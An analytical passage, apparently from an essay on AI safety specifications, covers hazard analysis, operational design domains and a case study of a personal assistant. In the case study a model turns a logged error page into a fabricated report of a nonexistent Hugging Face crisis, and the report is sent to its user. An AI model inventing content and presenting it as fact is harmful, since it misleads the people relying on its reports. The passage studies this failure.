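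Her example is an automated car. One requirement is that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. It could do that by cutting in front of somebody, so the safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Leveson separated a system's requirements from its safety constraints in much the same way.

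Developers could answer that their intentions already include safety. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm as one of its three goals for the Model Spec, and users and deploying companies cannot override the Spec's hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. A model that followed all of these rules would be safer than one that only did what users asked. Khlaaf's objection would then seem to apply only to developers with a narrow idea of alignment.

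This is a good reply to the charge that alignment ignores harm, but somebody still has to do hazard analysis to discover which harms to prohibit. Khlaaf expects even well-intentioned specifications to leave dangers unexplored, as happened when the doctors chose 200 units without knowing about weak kidneys. Her argument is strongest as a claim about method, that people should not treat evidence that a model behaves as they intended as evidence that it is safe.

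To make the analysis possible, she proposes that developers define an operational design domain, an idea from automated driving that describes the conditions under which a system should behave properly. Engineers can then look for hazards within those conditions. Without a defined domain, she argues, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risks. She recommends building on the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

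The most serious difficulty is that people value these models for having no fixed domain. Even if a model were given one, it might not be able to tell when it had left it. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A question about drug doses may come from a nurse, a novelist or somebody in danger. A narrow domain could also become an excuse, like the conditions of use in the pump's manual. If millions of people ask a model for medical advice, a statement that it is not for medical use does little to protect them.

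We think the proposal works better for products than for models. A bank that uses a language model to answer questions about mortgages can describe its customers, the topics and the point at which an employee must take over. Engineers can analyse those conditions and test whether the assumptions hold. OpenAI says that its Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, leaves open whether companies that deploy models should publish their own specifications. If they did, investigators would at least know which conditions a company had considered.

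The developer of a general-purpose model can still assess the uses it knows are common or especially dangerous. This covers less than Khlaaf wanted, but it doesn't unrealistically assume that people will use the model only in the ways listed.

### The invented platform crisis

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026. The assistant uses language models in about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which send its user summaries of recent information. In one incident, a mistake in the logging software saved an error page from a web service as ordinary data. A model received the error messages and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent the analysis in a routine digest, and no automatic check detected a problem.

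The harm was small, since one person received a false report. But the incident is useful because the possible specifications give different answers.

| Standard | Did the assistant comply? |
|---|---|
| What the model was trained to do, in Wu's account | Yes |
| The assistant's automatic tests and checks | Yes |
| The model developer's behaviour document | Probably no verdict |
| The deployer's instructions | Unsettled |
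| What the user had asked for | No |
| The function of a news digest | No, so it failed |

Wu writes that the model "behaved exactly as trained" in all four incidents of this kind, meaning that it continued its input fluently. Nearly any readable text would meet this standard, so we learn very little from the fact that the model met it. The standard is almost as weak as the one in Ladkin's proof about his refrigerator. Wu's description is fair for his purpose, which is to direct attention to the polluted input.

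By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks, which were the closest thing it had to a detailed written specification. The false digest violated none of them, so by that standard it is a clear case of compliant harm.

The developer's document is harder to apply. The assistant mainly used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the three behaviour documents that Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 came from other companies. If a Qwen model wrote the digest, there may have been no published document to check it against. OpenAI's document includes truthfulness among its defaults, so an OpenAI model that wrote the same digest would have violated it. Whether the digest counts as a violation could therefore depend on which company's model wrote it, which is a good reason not to rely on developers' documents alone.

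Wu later added explicit prohibitions on inventing content to the deployer's instructions. This suggests that the earlier instructions had not clearly covered the case, perhaps because it seemed obvious that a news service should not make up news. If so, whether the model complied with the earlier instructions depends on the convention for cases they don't mention.

The verdict by function is easy. Before the incident, anyone would have agreed that a digest of recent events should report events that happened. The chain is also fairly complete:

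1. The fault was the mistake in the logging software.
2. The first error was the error page stored as data, and the false analysis was a second error that followed from it.
3. The failure occurred when the assistant sent the digest.

If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the bad input is an external fault, and the model's tendency to build a story around error messages is the vulnerability that let the fault do harm. Correcting the logging would have prevented this incident. A model that reported unusable input would also have prevented it, and probably others like it.

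People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures that Wu counted. They could compare the output with what they knew about the world, which the automatic checks could not do. Wu also reviewed how the main system of checks had performed in 15 of the incidents. It had prevented none of them from happening the first time, but after he added what he learned from each incident, it blocked 87% from recurring.
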